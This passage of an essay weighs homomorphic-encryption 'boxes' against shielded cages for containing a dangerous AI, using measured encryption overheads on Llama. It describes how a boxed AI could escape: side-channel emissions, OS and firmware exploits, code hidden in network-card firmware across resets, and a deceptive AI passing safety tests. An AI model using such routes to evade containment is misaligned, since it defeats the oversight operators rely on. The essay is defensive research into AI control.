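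In other respects the post is too pessimistic. It estimates that the cost grows as λ⁴·2ᴸ, where L is the number of steps that must run in sequence. Each of Llama's 32 layers has at least six matrix multiplications in sequence, so L would be at least 192 and no computer could ever finish. Bootstrapping prevents this exponential growth. Reading the prompt with Llama takes 5,890 bootstraps, which at about 14.5 milliseconds each account for roughly 85 of the 241 seconds.

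Better hardware for ordinary AI has not widened the gap so far, though the post also expects it to. Encrypted inference runs on the same GPUs, so it benefits from the same improvements. In the figures from Jayashankar and colleagues, the overhead was about 14,000 on the A100 and 12,000 on the newer H100 and B200. Better software has helped even more. NEXUS, an earlier system, was estimated to take 13,271 seconds on four A100s, while You and colleagues need 59 seconds on the same number.

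Dedicated chips are unlikely to bring the overhead down to tenfold soon. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200 GPUs with several published chip designs, whose speeds come from simulations. One design was about as fast as the GPUs, and the fastest, which combines several chips, was 4.4 times as fast. These designs can't run Llama-3-8B because it needs more memory than they have. If the 4.4-fold speedup applied to Llama, the 43 seconds that eight GPUs take would fall to about ten seconds, which is still 500 times the unencrypted time on one GPU.

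The language-model figures are all too low for a box, because these systems keep the weights in plaintext. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed Llama's encoded weights from 112 terabytes to just under one by exploiting regular patterns in them. Encrypted weights look random, so they can't be compressed this way. A ciphertext also contains two polynomials where an encoded plaintext has one, so the same layout would need about 224 terabytes. Just copying that much data to a GPU at 63 gigabytes per second would take an hour, 15 times as long as the whole measured run. A more compact layout would reduce this, but an overhead of 10,000 is probably optimistic for a box.

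Designing the network for encryption would help. Magri and colleagues suggest shallow, wide networks that use simple polynomials instead of the usual activation functions. A company could train its next model this way, but the operators of a box may have to test an AI that somebody else designed.

### Thirty days or four minutes

With a 10,000-fold overhead, a job that takes an ordinary machine 30 days would take about 820 years on the same hardware. With a 3,000-fold overhead, it would take about 250 years. Adding machines does not speed up the work proportionally. In tests by You and colleagues, eight H100s processed Llama's prompt only 3.7 times as fast as one.

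An encrypted run of 30 days does as much work as about 260 seconds of ordinary computing. At 5.2 minutes per token, one A100 would generate at most about 8,300 tokens in that time, enough for a long answer from a small model.

This weakens the reply to the objection. The table above compares a decryptor that runs for ten seconds with an AI that runs for 30 days, but nobody could run that 30-day job under encryption. Any job that is feasible under encryption takes minutes without it, so the fair comparison is between ten seconds and about four minutes. The listener at the wall could then receive at most 9,400 bits from the unencrypted run, not 93 million.

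The other two rows of the table still favor encryption. In four minutes on an ordinary machine, Hal could exploit a bug in the operating system or alter the firmware, and every operation would give it some influence over the emissions. Under encryption, Hal never gets control of a machine, because the evaluator performs the same steps whatever Hal computes. This advantage is real but considerably smaller than the contrast between seconds and months suggests.

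The 2024 post's budget argument needs a similar adjustment. The post says that even with a tenfold overhead, an AI company would need a safety budget ten times its computing budget for developing capabilities. That is true if the company trains the whole model under encryption, as in the post's scenario, but testing a finished model on one short question would cost far less.

The post also warns that successful containment would concentrate power in whoever controls access to the AI. It suggests dividing the key and the computation among several parties, with an expected further hundredfold increase in overhead. Terrisse's three-machine scheme avoids most of that overhead by not using homomorphic encryption, but its secrecy depends on keeping the machines apart.

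### When the decryptor has to keep working

The reply depends on a decryptor that does very little. The decryptor in the 2024 post does much more than the one in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, because the operators decrypt the entire model if it passes its safety tests. A trillion weights would require about 120 million decryptions under one key, which would take 33 hours at a millisecond each. The operators would then have an unencrypted AI and would be relying entirely on the tests for safety, and the post acknowledges that a deceptive AI might pass them.

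Frequent decryption causes the same problem even if each result is small. Hybrid designs that save time by decrypting intermediate values nearby use the key throughout the run, so the shielded room would be in use the whole time the AI was running.

Conversation is the worst case. At 5.2 minutes per token, Hal would need almost nine hours to write a 100-token reply, and a thousand replies would take about a year. The key room would have to stay ready for that whole year to decrypt each of Hal's replies to the operators. The same is true of an AI that works as an agent, since it has to see the result of each action before choosing the next. For uses like these the objection is right, and the operators might as well run the AI in the shielded room.

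### Christiano's later doubts

Christiano later became skeptical of this kind of boxing. In an online discussion about offering a prize for a better homomorphic scheme, he said he didn't expect side-channel attacks by an extremely sophisticated AI to be an important part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI widely, or use it extensively internally, in ways that would let it cause a lot of trouble well before an AI confined to a very limited role could transform anything. He also said he wrote the original post before he was seriously involved in AI safety.

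He also thought the overhead would almost certainly be unacceptable, and that even a factor of ten was a lot to ask. He preferred ordinary protections against side channels, which have orders of magnitude less overhead. He also wanted people to be cautious about how they use an AI's output and how far they let it pursue plans they can't understand.

His argument about deployment is a persuasive reason not to prioritize encrypted boxes, because a box does nothing about an AI that already has access to email, code and company networks. The argument doesn't show that a box is useless in the rare case from the original post, where someone has a program that looks too dangerous to run even once. The overhead of encryption applies in both cases, and the measurements so far support his objection to it, since the lowest is still hundreds of times the factor he found hard to accept.

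Another participant in the discussion proposed a setup that operators could build with existing technology. One-way links would carry data into Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals), where the AI would run unencrypted on isolated test hardware. The operators would reset the hardware completely after each test.

If the key needs a shielded room anyway, the AI could instead run unencrypted inside a shielded cage, with a one-way link for input. It would run at full speed, and there would be no secret key for a listener to steal. The one-way link stops the AI from sending data back along the input wire. The operators still need a way to get the result out, however, and whoever reads it faces the same risks as with an encrypted box. Like any shielded room, the cage also needs filtered power.

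The reset is the hardest part to guarantee. A reset that clears the disks may miss the firmware in a network card or management controller, where a capable AI could leave code for the next test. The operators could replace those parts each time or use every machine only once, which adds expense but doesn't slow the AI down. For most tests, the cage is therefore the better choice. Encryption makes sense if the operators fear Hal could take over any machine it runs on and their question is small enough to answer with a few minutes of ordinary computing.
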